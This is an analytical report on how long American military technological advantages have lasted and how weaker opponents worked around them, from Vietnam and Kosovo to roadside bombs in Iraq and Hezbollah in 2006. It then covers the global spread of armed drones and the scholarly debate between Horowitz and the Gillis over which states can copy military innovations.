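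It also started from a weaker position, because rivals could begin from many of the same commercial products. Krepinevich had expected the most important military technologies to come increasingly from commercial companies, as AI and small drones did.

### How long the advantages lasted

| Advantage | Counted from | Counted to | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| First offset | Eisenhower takes office, 1953 | 108 Soviet long-range missiles, 1962 | 9 years |
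| First offset | Eisenhower takes office, 1953 | Nuclear parity, early 1970s | Just under 20 years |
| Second offset: counter | Gulf War, 1991 | F-117 shot down, 1999 | 8 years |
| Second offset: partial copy | Gulf War, 1991 | Large, accurate Chinese missile force, by 2015 | At most 24 years |
| Second offset: full copy | Gulf War, 1991 | None by 2013 | More than 22 years |
| Second offset: strategic effect near Taiwan | Gulf War, 1991 | Too few usable American bases, 2017 (projected) | About 26 years |
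| Third offset | Hagel's order, 2014 | Name dropped, 2018 | No window |

Counted from 1991, the second offset lasted from eight years to more than 25, depending on the end point. The eight-year figure ends with the loss of one aircraft, which took away very little of the advantage. The longer figure is therefore better, though it applies only near China. Counting from the successful tests of 1982 would add nine years to either figure.

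Even so, the advantage lasted 26 years as much because American forces lacked a capable opponent as because of the technology. The Soviet Union, the only rival that had studied the problem in depth, dropped out of the competition at the start. As late as 2013, American forces had never fought an opponent with large numbers of guided weapons, even short-range ones. Watts compares this with the fast armoured warfare that Germany introduced in 1939. Germany's enemies were fighting for survival, and Soviet forces had stopped its armour by 1943.

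### Is the lead gone?

Two essays in *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), the July/August issue of Foreign Affairs, disagree about what remains of the American lead. In *Losing the War of the Future* (2026), Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security argues that American technological dominance is waning. He thinks the United States, which once had large leads in stealth and precision weapons, will have no such advantage in drones and AI. American companies still build the most capable AI models, so his argument about AI is more convincing for weapons in the field than for research.

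Dennis Blair, a retired admiral who once commanded American forces in the Pacific, takes the opposite view in *The Mirage of China's Military Edge*. He argues that China cannot conquer Taiwan and that trends in military technology favour Taiwan and the United States, according to Semafor's *China's limited defense capacity*. In his judgement, China's rapid modernisation has only brought its maritime capabilities to the level of France, Japan and Britain. The news site Domino Theory reports that Blair also cites Pentagon war games in which China consistently fails to take the island even when both sides' secret weapons are included, though outsiders cannot check those games.

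Others are much more pessimistic. The Belfer Center's *Great Military Rivalry* (2021) judged that the United States would probably lose a limited war over Taiwan or have to escalate to a wider one. Kavanagh (2026) points out that the American government admits in its 2025 National Security Strategy that it cannot deter China in the western Pacific without allies' help. A War on the Rocks reply (2026) to Blair and like-minded analysts finds some merit in their arguments but says that deterrence requires urgent investment.

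Blair and Scharre can both be largely right, because Scharre is writing about a general lead in technology and Blair about whether China can carry an army across a strait and keep it supplied. Heginbotham and colleagues note that China would need an advantage in nearly every kind of operation at once to do this, while the United States could succeed with an advantage in only a few. They estimated that American submarines alone could destroy almost 40% of China's amphibious ships in a week.

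The spread of precision weapons also works against China when it is the attacker, so the loss of the American monopoly does not automatically give China the upper hand. Watts expected that Japan, or even Vietnam with American help, could make nearby waters too dangerous for Chinese forces. The kinds of missiles that threaten American carriers would also threaten a Chinese invasion fleet.

*The Arsenal of Democracy* (2025) argues that the problem is more practical, because the United States still has its technological edge but is losing the ability to field it quickly and in large numbers. An early sign came in Afghanistan in 2001, when American forces used about half of their roughly 10,000 satellite-guidance kits for bombs in nine weeks against an enemy with hardly any air defences. Production was then 750 kits a month, and the second production line that would raise it to 5,000 did not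 open until 2003.

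## How weaker opponents got around superior forces, 1965-2021

American forces used half their bomb guidance kits against the Taliban in 2001, but the Taliban retook Kabul in August 2021. In those twenty years, the Taliban never built an air force or found a way to stop a guided bomb. They mostly avoided battles where such bombs mattered, and they were still fighting when the Americans left. Some scholars attribute outcomes like this to political will, others to the way the weaker side fights.

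### Outlasting the stronger side

France controlled Indochina for more than sixty years with a local army of 15,000, then lost the war there in 1954 with nearly 200,000 troops. Mack (1975), in *Why Big Nations Lose Small Wars*, traces such defeats to an imbalance in what the two sides have at stake. The rebels are fighting for survival, but they cannot invade the great power, so it never has to mobilise fully. Even at the peak of the Vietnam War in 1968, the American troops in Vietnam were less than a quarter of one per cent of the American population. Although rebels cannot destroy the troops a great power keeps at home, they can make its government unwilling to send them.

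Arreguín-Toft (2001), in *How the Weak Win Wars*, objects to Mack's theory because great powers often fight over distant places as if their survival depended on it. The theory also doesn't explain why some small wars end quickly, or why weaker sides have won more often over time. Arreguín-Toft thinks the match between the two sides' strategies matters more. A direct strategy attacks the enemy's armed forces, while an indirect one attacks the enemy's will to fight, through guerrilla warfare or, on the stronger side, violence against civilians. If both sides choose the same approach, nothing shields the weaker side from the stronger side's power. If they choose opposite approaches, the war drags on, which favours the weaker side.

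He tested this on wars from 1800 to 1998, measuring each side's power as its population multiplied by the size of its armed forces. He halved the stronger side's figure, because large states have other commitments, and kept the wars in which the halved figure was still at least five times the weaker side's. For the United States and North Vietnam in 1965, the ratio was (194 million × 2.5 million ÷ 2) ÷ (19 million × 256,000), or about 50 to 1.

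Arreguín-Toft found that the stronger side won 76% of wars in which both sides used the same approach, but the weaker side won 63% of those in which they used opposite approaches. Wars with opposite approaches also lasted longer, averaging 4.9 years compared with 2.7. He counted stalemates and unfinished wars as defeats for the stronger side, which raises the weaker side's share of wins.

The 63% is based on few cases. His figures for each half-century imply that the two sides used opposite approaches in only about 22 of 170 wars, and that the weaker side won about 14 of those. The weaker side won more wars, roughly 35, when both sides used the same approach, but only because such wars were much more common. Most victories by weaker sides therefore need another explanation.

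One explanation is that his measure counts people and ignores the quality of their weapons. By that measure, Japan was the weaker side against China in 1894 and Russia in 1904, although it had a modern army and navy by then. A fairer test of technology's effect may now be possible, because *Arms Diffusion, War, and Repression* (Hariri and Wingender 2025) records when every state adopted each of 29 military technologies between 1816 and 2023.

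### Vietnam, 1965-1973

American forces in Vietnam had far more artillery and aircraft than their opponents and destroyed North Vietnamese regular units in most of the early pitched battles. The North Vietnamese responded by quickly moving so close that the Americans could not call in artillery or air strikes without endangering their own troops. They also shifted more effort to guerrilla war in the South. American firepower then became a liability because it killed many villagers and turned others against the United States.

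Vietnam's government later put the communist side's military dead at 1.1 million, compared with about 58,000 Americans. The Tet Offensive of 1968, a wave of attacks on South Vietnamese cities, was a military disaster for the communists, but Mack considers it the turning point of the war because of its effect on American politics. Arreguín-Toft judges that the United States had beaten the North militarily by 1969. The United States still could not get the concessions it wanted, and it withdrew in 1973.

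After American forces had left, North Vietnam ended the war by taking Saigon in 1975 with a conventional army that had tanks and heavy artillery, not through guerrilla warfare.

The United States probably could not have won by using an indirect strategy of its own, such as violence against civilians. Arreguín-Toft finds that such violence can defeat guerrillas militarily but backfires when the aim is lasting political control. French troops used torture to break the rebel network in Algiers in 1957, but the torture fed opposition to the war in France, which gave up Algeria within about five years.

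### Hiding from firepower

An army can also reduce the effect of superior weapons without becoming a guerrilla force. The defence analyst Stephen Biddle argues in *Military Power* (2004) that firepower has been too deadly since the early twentieth century for troops to move in large groups in the open. By 1918 the main armies had developed what Biddle calls the modern system. Troops spread out, use cover and concealment, move in small groups while others fire to keep the enemy under cover, and hold reserves far behind the front.

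As weapons improve, they do more and more damage to exposed troops, but much less to troops who follow these rules. In Operation Goodwood in July 1944, for example, the British attacked in Normandy with massed tanks, heavy bombing and superior numbers, but failed against a deep, well-hidden German defence.

Biddle finds that technology has been a poor predictor of who wins. One reason may be that the technology gap between opponents in land wars from 1956 to 1992 averaged under three years. This weakens his evidence, because wars between opponents with such similar technology can't show what a gap of twenty years would do.

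### Serbian decoys, 1999

NATO controlled the air over Kosovo in 1999, but its pilots stayed above 10,000 feet to avoid Serbian guns and shoulder-launched missiles. According to *Airpower Made It Work* (Grant, 1999), Serbian forces spread about 40,000 troops and 300 tanks among the province's burned-out villages and abandoned buildings. They also put out growing numbers of decoys. A NATO pilot recalls in an NDU Press article (2019) that Serbian troops drove from village to village in civilian vehicles, which NATO's rules did not allow pilots to attack.

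On 10 June the Pentagon said how much of the army NATO had destroyed. The second column below shows its numbers and percentages, which Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Echoes From Allied Force* reprints. They imply how many weapons should have survived. The last column shows how many weapons observers counted leaving Kosovo, as reported by The Times (1999).

| Weapon | Claimed destroyed | Implied survivors | Counted leaving |
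|---|---|---|---|
| Tanks | 122 (41%) | 176 | At least 250 |
| Armoured personnel carriers | 222 (33%) | 451 | 450 |
| Artillery and mortars | 454 (50%) | 454 | 600 |

If the Pentagon's starting totals were right, it overcounted destroyed tanks by at least 70 and artillery by almost 150, though its figure for personnel carriers is consistent with those totals. Ground surveys found even fewer losses, with investigators confirming only 52 destroyed armoured vehicles and artillery pieces, compared with a first estimate of 880, according to StrategyPage's *Warplanes* (2001). Newsweek accused the Air Force of a cover-up in 2000. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *True Blue* replies that Newsweek had only a working draft of one part of the assessment.

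Serbia kept most of its tanks partly because of decoys and partly because bad weather forced NATO to abandon 56% of 6,766 planned sorties. But an army scattered among villages to hide is badly placed to fight a ground invasion. Serbia still lost Kosovo, because NATO could bomb power stations, bridges and other targets that nobody could hide.

### Roadside bombs in Iraq and Afghanistan

After the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American troops could defeat almost any group that fought them in open battle. Insurgents instead planted bombs along the roads that supply convoys and patrols had to use. A bomb often cost a few hundred dollars or less, and many early ones had radio triggers made from mobile phones, car-key fobs or garage-door openers.

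The United States sent thousands of jammers to block the trigger signals. Bomb-makers turned to buried wires and pressure plates, which a jammer cannot affect. Some used infrared sensors that reacted to the heat of a passing engine and set off a charge that drove a copper slug through armour. American troops then mounted a heated decoy on a pole in front of their vehicles to set the bomb off too early. The bomb-makers responded by angling the charge backwards to hit the vehicle behind the decoy.

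From 2007 the Pentagon spent over $40 billion on more than 20,000 heavily armoured vehicles with V-shaped hulls that deflect a blast from below. The vehicles saved many lives, but the early models were too heavy for many Afghan roads. Insurgents in Afghanistan made larger bombs from fertiliser, often in plastic containers with so little metal that detectors missed them. Many of these bombs killed or maimed soldiers who were on foot, where the vehicles could not protect them.

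Roadside bombs caused about half of American combat deaths in Iraq and Afghanistan, but their effectiveness varied. American deaths in Iraq fell by almost two thirds from 2007 to 2008. By then the United States had sent more troops and many Sunni tribes had turned against the insurgents, which probably helped more than any single device for countering the bombs. In Afghanistan, the Taliban lost tens of thousands of fighters but kept recruiting and had a refuge across the border in Pakistan.

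### Hezbollah, 2006

Israel had complete control of the air when it went to war with Hezbollah, the Lebanese armed movement, in July 2006. On the second day its aircraft destroyed more than 50 long-range rocket launchers in 34 minutes. But Hezbollah also had thousands of short-range rockets, most of them within 20 kilometres of the border. It fired about 4,000 rockets in 34 days, including 220 on the last day, and killed 53 civilians.

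To stop the rockets, Israel had to send in ground troops. Biddle and Friedman (2008) interviewed 36 Israeli officers about the fighting for *The 2006 Lebanon Campaign and the Future of Warfare*. Unlike typical guerrillas, most Hezbollah fighters wore uniforms, and they hid in bunkers, buildings and rough ground rather than among civilians, most of whom had fled. At one outpost, 20 fighters held a hilltop for 12 hours until Israeli troops killed them all. In the Saluqi valley, guided missiles hit 11 Israeli tanks in a single ambush.

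Hezbollah lost an estimated 650 to 750 fighters, about six for each of the 119 Israeli soldiers killed. Even so, it inflicted more Israeli casualties per fighter than any Arab state's army had in the wars of 1956, 1967, 1973 and 1982. It was weaker on the attack. None of its counterattacks involved more than a few dozen fighters or retook the ground it aimed for.

Hezbollah does not fit neatly into Arreguín-Toft's two categories, because it apparently defended ground directly in order to protect an indirect campaign of rocket fire against Israeli cities. Biddle and Friedman's evidence comes from Israeli soldiers, so they had to infer what Hezbollah's commanders intended. They think almost every war is asymmetric, because a weaker side rarely copies the stronger side's strategy. Japan in the Second World War, for example, had a large conventional military, but its only hope was to make the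 Americans decide that victory was not worth the losses.

### The Millennium Challenge exercise, 2002

The American military had seen this problem in a simulation before it invaded Iraq. Millennium Challenge 2002 was a $250 million exercise to test whether better information, communications and precision weapons could win a war quickly, according to National Security Journal. Paul Van Riper, a retired Marine general, commanded the opposing side, an unnamed Middle Eastern country. He sent sensitive messages by courier and signalled to aircraft with lanterns, which left little radio traffic to intercept. In the simulation, his surprise attack sank 16 American ships with 20,000 people aboard.

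An adjudicator ruled that the attack would not have succeeded in a real war and "refloated" all but four of the ships, The Spokesman-Review reports. Van Riper quit after the organisers restricted what his side could do. A spokesman for Joint Forces Command, which ran the exercise, insisted that it had properly validated the main concepts, according to the article *Millennium Challenge 2002*. But the command's own review acknowledged limits on free play, according to Task & Purpose's *The lost lesson of Millennium Challenge 2002*. *Six Rules for Wargaming* (Anderson and Dilegge, 2015), co-written by a member of Van Riper's team, treats the exercise as a model of how not to run a war game.

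Van Riper's success showed that an opponent could avoid using the communications that the American plan relied on intercepting. It does not prove that a real fleet would have sunk, because the ships and missiles were simulated. The restarted exercise was even less useful as evidence, because the opponent was no longer free to look for weaknesses. Just Security draws a parallel with Iran's conduct in the 2026 war.

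### When circumvention fails

The weaker side's record in actual wars probably overstates a randomly chosen weak state's chances against a stronger opponent. A government that expects to lose may accept the stronger side's demands without fighting, and databases of wars leave out such cases.

Weaker sides also can't choose their strategy freely. Guerrillas need a refuge and a population willing to support them, and both would help a weaker side whatever strategy it used. Arreguín-Toft checked for one such advantage, outside help, and found that even without it, weaker sides were three times as likely to succeed when the two sides used opposite approaches.

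Iraq's regular army shows how much skill hiding requires. In 1991 it left its forces exposed to American weapons. In Biddle's simulation of one tank battle from that war, American losses rose sharply when the Iraqis used better tactics against the same American technology. In 2003 the army again concealed and prepared its positions poorly, far worse than Hezbollah did in 2006, and Baghdad fell in three weeks. The insurgents who followed had much weaker weapons than the army but did far more damage to American forces.

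Which side counts as the winner can also depend on when the war is judged. Arreguín-Toft's 2005 book, according to the Belfer Center, treated Afghanistan as a war the United States had won in a few months in 2002, but by 2021 the United States had lost it.

A country can suffer a political defeat and still keep its technical lead. The United States left Vietnam in 1973 with much more accurate bombs than it had in 1965, and it used their successors to devastating effect against Iraq in 1991.

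## The spread of precision weapons and armed drones, 2001-2026

The insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan had to hide from American aircraft because they could not strike accurately from the air themselves. Many armed groups, and dozens of states that could never afford an air force like the American one, can now do so, most of them with drones.

The United States carried out its first strike with an armed drone in November 2001, in Afghanistan. The drone was a Predator, a slow propeller aircraft that could circle over an area for many hours and send live video to a distant crew. When the crew saw a target, they could fire a missile at it from the same aircraft. This partly solved the problem of 1991, when American pilots could rarely find Iraq's mobile launchers in time. But modern air defences could easily shoot a Predator down, so it was mainly useful against opponents without them.

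### How many states have armed drones

Before 2011 only the United States, Britain and Israel had armed drones, according to Horowitz, Schwartz and Fuhrmann in *China Has Made Drone Warfare Global* (2020). Figures for later years vary widely. Molloy, in *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army, writes that more than 40 countries had armed drones by 2024 and that 118 have them today.

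The figure of 118 probably includes unarmed surveillance drones, since otherwise the number would have almost tripled in two years. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Uncrewed military systems* estimates that more than 100 countries have military drones of some kind, but that only about 40 had armed ones in the early 2020s.

Molloy takes the 2024 figure from a statistics website called Worldostats and gives no source for the 118. The website is doubtful. Its fleet sizes for Egypt, Iraq, Jordan, the United Arab Emirates, Qatar and Kuwait, repeated in Shafaq News' *Iraq ranks third in Arab world for drone fleet in 2026* (2026), are 372, 369, 366, 363, 360 and 357. Real fleets are unlikely to differ by exactly three drones from one country to the next.

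The campaign group Drone Wars UK has published more consistent counts. It counts states with large, reusable armed drones, such as the American Reaper and the Turkish Bayraktar TB2, and cites the evidence for each. It leaves out one-way attack drones, which destroy themselves on hitting their target, so the number of states with armed drones of any kind must be higher. The last three figures for armed drones below come from its lists, *Armed drones proliferation update* (2022), *Armed Drone Proliferation* (2025) and *States operating armed MALE drones* (2026). The figures for military drones of any kind come from Business Insider.

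| Date | States with armed drones | States with any military drones |
|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | 3 | About 60 |
| 2019 | 18 to 21 | 95 |
| May 2022 | 26 | |
| March 2025 | 48 | |
| November 2026 | 54 | |

The range for 2019 reflects an ambiguity in the research. Horowitz and his co-authors write that 18 countries obtained armed drones between 2011 and 2019, which would make 21 owners with the original three. But *Do Armed Drones Counter Terrorism, Or Are They Counterproductive?* (Schwartz, Fuhrmann and Horowitz) puts the total at 18.

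Measured by use, the original owners of armed drones kept their lead for about 14 years. Pakistan announced its first strike in September 2015, using a drone that analysts think it built under Chinese licence, and Iraq used a Chinese drone that December. Even then, the newcomers had copied only part of the American system. In Fortune's *These countries have armed drones* (2016), the political scientist Sarah Kreps wrote that the United States and a few allies had the satellites, data links and foreign bases to strike almost anywhere, and she placed countries flying Chinese drones in a lower tier.

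### Chinese, Turkish and Iranian suppliers

The United States rarely sold armed drones because it belongs to the Missile Technology Control Regime, an agreement among supplier states to export such systems only in exceptional cases. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which usually bought American weapons, reportedly turned to China instead. CNAS's *Drone Proliferation Dataset* (2024) counts 69 sales of armed drones to 40 countries between 2018 and September 2023. Turkey made about 45 of these sales, China 18 and the United States 6. American restraint reduced the United States' influence over the buyers but did little to stop the spread of armed drones.

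Chinese drones disappointed some buyers. Jordan received six in 2016 and later put them up for sale, and by 2019 Iraq reportedly had only one of its first batch still working. Turkey had overtaken China as the largest supplier by 2021. It delivered quickly, and its drones had attracted good publicity in Libya and in Azerbaijan's war with Armenia. Since the beginning of 2021, 24 countries have acquired their first armed drones from Turkey. Croatia ordered six Bayraktar TB2s, with weapons, training and maintenance, for about $95 million.

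Iran, by contrast, supplied many of its drones to allies already at war or preparing for it. CNAS lists Hezbollah, the Houthi movement in Yemen and Palestinian Islamic Jihad among the recipients of Iranian one-way attack drones. In 2022 Iran also began supplying Russia, a far stronger military power that had put its own first large armed drone into service only two years earlier.

Other groups build their own drones. Resistance fighters in Myanmar began by adding small explosives to drones made for photography and farming, and later assembled drones from commercial parts. Vision of Humanity's *How drones have shaped the nature of conflict* reports that they relied largely on online instructions and parts ordered from China. The conflict-monitoring organisation ACLED has recorded more than 2,100 strikes by Myanmar's resistance groups since December 2021. Export controls on large drones can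 do little to prevent this, because the parts are ordinary consumer goods.

### From Mosul to Mexico

The Islamic State was an early user of such improvised weapons. In October 2016 it killed two Kurdish soldiers with a cheap drone carrying explosives, as Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann report in *Drone Proliferation Matters, But Not For the Reasons You Think* (2016). During the battle for the Iraqi city of Mosul, which began that month, the group also dropped grenades on Iraqi troops from quadcopters, small drones with four rotors. The troops had to watch for attacks from above even though their own side controlled the air, but they still took the city in July 2017.

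On 14 September 2019, drones and cruise missiles hit the Saudi oil plants at Abqaiq and Khurais and briefly cut Saudi oil production by about half. Saudi Arabia restored most of its production within weeks. The Houthis claimed responsibility, but the United States and Saudi Arabia blamed Iran. The attackers needed no network to track their targets, because oil plants don't move. Saudi Arabia had expensive American air defences, but they were mainly designed to stop aircraft and ballistic missiles rather than small, low-flying drones.

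In 2020 Azerbaijan showed that drones could be effective against a regular army. It ordered Bayraktar TB2s in June and used them that autumn against Armenian forces in Nagorno-Karabakh, a region the two countries had fought over since the Soviet Union broke up. So little time passed between order and use that Drone Wars UK thinks Turkish contractors may have flown them. The drones destroyed many tanks and guns, and Azerbaijan won in 44 days. Azerbaijan also used loitering munitions, which circle until they find a target and then dive into it. According to CNAS, these weapons had existed since the late 1980s but attracted significant international interest only after this war. Drones did not win the war alone, since Azerbaijani infantry had to capture the hill town of Shusha on foot.

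The Houthis began attacking ships in the Red Sea in late 2023. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz describes their drones as "flying lawnmowers" that cost $20,000 to $50,000 each, while the US Navy shot them down with missiles costing $2 million. Each interception cost 40 to 100 times as much as the drone, but $2 million is a reasonable price for saving a destroyer worth about $2 billion. The bigger problem is that a navy can run out of missiles. Many shipping companies also avoided the Red Sea and sent their vessels around Africa, so the Houthis disrupted trade without having to defeat the navy.

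Mexican cartels took up drones at about the same time as armies did. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang, 2026) cites 5 drone attacks in 2020, 107 in 2021, 233 in 2022 and 260 in the first half of 2023. It also mentions reports from 2025 that people linked to cartels joined Ukraine's International Legion to get drone training, but reports that late can't show that this training caused the earlier increase.

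Counts like these vary widely by source. In Colombia, where armed groups have followed a similar path, ACLED counted 149 drone attacks in 2025 and the defence ministry counted 333, according to The Guardian. Both counts were higher than in 2024, when ACLED counted 38 and the ministry 61.

### Do drones change who wins?

In a 2016 study of drone proliferation, Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann expected large drones to matter little in wars between states, because air defences could shoot them down. For the same reason, they thought a government could not use large drones to threaten a well-defended neighbour. Surveillance drones might even reduce tension along a border by making it harder to prepare a surprise attack unseen.

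They thought drones would matter more inside countries than between them. Autocrats have often had trouble crushing protests because soldiers refused to fire on their fellow citizens. A drone force needs far fewer people, and the regime can station them in one place under its most loyal officers. Armed groups could also benefit, since a drone carrying explosives can replace a suicide bomber.

Michael Boyle replied to the article by Horowitz and colleagues, and they answered him, in *Debating Drone Proliferation* (Boyle, Horowitz and colleagues, 2017). A central question in the wider debate is whether air defences can find drones at all. Calcara, Gilli and colleagues (2022) cite Boyle's later book *The Drone Age* (2020), among other works, for the view that air defences struggle to find drones because they are small and can fly low and slowly.

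Another key question is how much support drones need. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli argued in 2016 that few states could use advanced drones well, because flying them also requires trained people, communications and bases. If they are right, the aircraft is the cheapest part of the capability, and a country that buys one still needs the rest.

*Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War* (2022), co-written by Andrea and Mauro Gilli, extends Stephen Biddle's ideas about land warfare to the air. Attackers and air defenders each try to find the other without being found, and whoever does this badly suffers heavy losses. The article argues that drones are still part of this contest. It rejects the common claims that drones favour the attacker, make weak states the equals of strong ones, and make close combat unnecessary. In the three cases it studies, Libya, Syria and Nagorno-Karabakh, the results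 depended on air defences, electronic warfare and the skill of the people involved.

The war in Ukraine soon supported this view of large drones. Ukraine used its Bayraktar TB2s extensively against advancing Russian columns in the first months of the 2022 invasion, but they have almost never been seen since August of that year, so their advantage lasted about six months at most. When American politicians proposed sending Reapers, US officials and Ukrainian pilots objected that Russia would shoot them down.

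The 2022 article did not cover small drones, which now cause more casualties in Ukraine than any other weapon, according to IISS's *UAVs* (2026). The prediction that drones would matter little between states has therefore proved wrong for small drones. Horowitz and his co-authors had limited that prediction to the drones of 2016, and thought swarms, stealth or higher speed might make later drones matter more. The most important change was that drones became cheap enough to use in huge numbers. Horowitz now calls this "precise mass" and believes it has changed the character of war.

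But even in Ukraine, neither side has gained a decisive edge from drones. CNAS (2024) says this is partly because many of the technologies are commercial, so each side quickly copies the other. Horowitz argues that first movers gain most from weapons that are expensive, complicated and of no use to civilians. Stealth aircraft fit this description, but small drones are close to the opposite.

The prediction about use inside countries has held up fairly well. Burkina Faso, Ethiopia, Mali and Nigeria have all used drones against insurgents or rebels at home. But these are mostly civil wars, whereas the 2016 argument was about the suppression of unarmed protesters. *How Drones Make Civil Wars Worse* (Schwartz, Chin and Bartos, 2025) argues that drones make such wars longer, deadlier and harder to end.

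### Owning drones and using them well

Drone Wars UK's list includes many countries that own armed drones but have little ability to use them. Turkmenistan showed three at a parade in 2021 and may have bought them for prestige. Niger received its first six before it had finished their base or trained its pilots and image analysts. Satellite images and news reports show drones in eastern Libya, but contractors probably operate them.

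Putting a drone into service can take years from the date of the order, even though training a crew takes only months. Malaysia ordered three Turkish drones in May 2023. Its first crew trained in Turkey in 2025 and qualified that November, and the first drone arrived in April 2026. Azerbaijan took only a few months in 2020, which looks exceptional by comparison and is easier to understand if Turks flew the drones.

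A drone crew can hit what it aims at and still kill the wrong people. A Nigerian drone strike in December 2023 killed at least 85 civilians at a religious festival. The military had misidentified the people on the ground, and better drones would not have prevented that mistake.

Armed groups have made the fastest gains. Vision of Humanity reports that the number of groups that carried out at least one drone attack rose from 6 in 2018 to 91 in 2023, while the number of states using drones rose from 16 to 40. However, the count includes groups that attacked only once, and most of the groups fly small drones with small explosive charges over short distances. They lack the satellites, secure data links and airfields that large drones need, and they depend on parts from abroad. They also still need fighters on the ground to hold territory.

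The armed groups that come closest to a state's capabilities usually have a state behind them. Iran backs the Houthis. In Sudan, the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces receive drones through networks linked to the United Arab Emirates, according to ACLED findings reported in The Independent's *Drones are making Sudan's war even deadlier for civilians* (2026). Without such help, even a captured drone is of limited use. The Somali militant group al-Shabaab seized a crashed Bayraktar TB2 in November 2024, but to fly one it would also need a ground station, a trained crew and a supply of missiles.

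## Theories of who can copy a military innovation, 2010-2019

Owning a weapon, as al-Shabaab owns its Bayraktar, is different from being able to fight with it. The political scientist Michael Horowitz built a general theory on this difference in *The Diffusion of Military Power* and applied it to narrow AI in 2018. Andrea Gilli and Mauro Gilli challenged one of his main statistical tests. They later argued that the most advanced weapons have become much harder to copy than most scholars, including Horowitz, assumed.

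### Money and the ability to change

Horowitz's theory covers major military innovations, which he defines as large changes in how leading armed forces fight. A new weapon alone does not count. An innovation starts to spread at its "demonstration point", when the first user shows other states what it can do. For the atomic bomb, this was Hiroshima. Other states can then adopt the innovation, try to counter it, or seek safety in alliances or neutrality.

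Horowitz argues that how widely a military innovation spreads depends partly on its financial intensity, which is mainly the cost of each unit. He treats an innovation as less demanding if the technology also has civilian uses.

The second is organisational capital, a force's capacity to change its doctrine, training and education. Nobody can observe this directly, so Horowitz uses three indicators, according to the Yale Review of International Studies' *Book Review*. The first is how broadly the force defines its main task, judged from internal documents. The US Marines define theirs more broadly than the US Army does, and so should find it easier to change. The second is the share of its budget spent on experiments. The third is the organisation's age, measured from the state's last regime change or defeat in a major war, on the theory that old organisations become rigid.

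A state has the adoption capacity for an innovation if it has enough money and organisational capacity to meet the innovation's requirements. High requirements of either kind slow the spread, but they favour different states. High financial costs protect states that are already rich and powerful. High organisational demands give the first user a longer lead, and they can hurt a leading power that is too resistant to change.

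| | Low organisational demands | High organisational demands |
|---|---|---|
| Low cost | Fastest spread, short lead, established powers lose ground | Uneven spread, longer lead, flexible newcomers gain |
| High cost | Spread mostly among rich states, short lead among them | Slowest spread, longest lead |

### Carriers, bombs, battleships and suicide attacks

Horowitz tested the theory on four innovations. One was the aircraft carrier, which is expensive and organisationally demanding. A navy has to run the ship, launch and recover aircraft, and coordinate all this with its other forces. The Soviet Union tried to master carrier warfare for decades and failed.

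Nuclear weapons are expensive but make low organisational demands, because even a crude bomb is so destructive that its owner does not have to learn a new way of fighting. There were still some demands, as the early American trouble with assembling bombs showed. Horowitz expected the cost to fall as knowledge spread and more scientists gained experience, which would let poorer states acquire the weapons. A state can also spread the cost of a nuclear programme over many years, which it cannot do with a battleship.

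The battle fleets of the early twentieth century, centered on ships like HMS Dreadnought, were moderately demanding in both respects, and several industrial powers built them.

Suicide bombing is cheap but hard for an established organisation to adopt, because it kills experienced members and a group with many layers of leadership has many people who can veto it. Horowitz thinks this is why older groups that had succeeded with other methods, such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA, did not adopt it, while al-Qaeda did.

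None of the four cases combines low cost with low organisational demands, the combination that small drones come closest to. The cases therefore do not test the theory's prediction that innovations of this kind spread fastest.

The Yale Review of International Studies also objects that Horowitz defines carrier adoption so strictly that France, which operates a smaller carrier with catapults, does not count. It adds that the theory barely accounts for how much a state wants a weapon. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite being very poor, and South Korea gave up its nuclear programme after the United States promised to protect it.

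The most serious objection is that the reasoning can become circular. If organisational capital is hard to measure, analysts may infer that a state had enough of it because the state succeeded. Horowitz's coding adds to this risk, because he judges how much organisational capital an innovation requires by how much its first user had. A simple innovation first used by an unusually flexible force would therefore seem to require a lot of it.

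### Why the Royal Navy lost its lead in carriers

Britain invented the aircraft carrier. Forces News' *HMS Argus* calls the Argus, which entered service in 1918, the first true carrier. According to Air University's *Losing the Crown*, the Royal Navy was unmatched in size and power at that time but lost its lead within thirty years.

Horowitz (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power*, attributes the carrier part of this decline to the Royal Navy's success with battleships. Its admirals had made their careers in battleships and first saw carriers as support for them, with aircraft that would fly ahead, find the enemy and report where the battleships' shells were landing. The American and Japanese navies had less invested in battleships and realised that a carrier could be a mobile airfield, with aircraft that sank ships themselves.

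The Royal Air Force's control of the navy's aircraft from 1918 until 1939 also held the navy back. It left the navy with few senior officers who knew how to fly and little say over what aircraft it received. This explanation fits Horowitz's emphasis on organisation, but it is different from the explanation that the navy was attached to battleships.

The British did eventually use carriers to strike. In November 1940, 21 old-fashioned biplanes from one British carrier put three Italian battleships out of action in Taranto harbour. Japan, however, had built a fleet around carrier strikes, and thirteen months later it attacked Pearl Harbor with about 350 aircraft from six carriers.

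Horowitz warns that the United States, like the Royal Navy, could invent a technology and see others make better use of it. A leading force has trouble making the case for changing how it fights, and it may not notice the problem until it is too late.

### The dispute over suicide bombing

The suicide bombing case had the most data. Horowitz compared 233 terrorist groups, 41 of which had used suicide attacks, and found that younger groups were more likely to adopt the tactic. He took this as evidence that flexible organisations find it easier to change.

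Gilli and Gilli reanalysed the data in 2014. Their main objection, which they repeat in *Authors' Response to Michael C. Horowitz* (Gilli and Gilli, 2015), is that Horowitz measured how long ago each group had formed rather than how old it became. He subtracted each group's founding year from 2006, so a group that formed in 1983 and collapsed a year later had an age of 23, while one that formed in 2005 had an age of 1.

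Of the 41 adopters, 18 (44%) formed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. These groups may have used suicide attacks for reasons unrelated to bureaucracy, either because the 2001 attacks had made the method famous or because the groups were founded to carry out such attacks.

Gilli and Gilli also thought size was a better measure of rigidity than age. They objected that Horowitz assumed every group was equally interested in suicide attacks, and therefore that any group that did not use them was unable to. They proposed that groups turn to suicide bombing when their enemy is hard to hit in other ways, and measured that difficulty by the number of armoured vehicles per hundred soldiers in the enemy's army. Once they controlled for this, the link between a group's age and its adoption of suicide bombing was no longer statistically significant in seven of their nine models.

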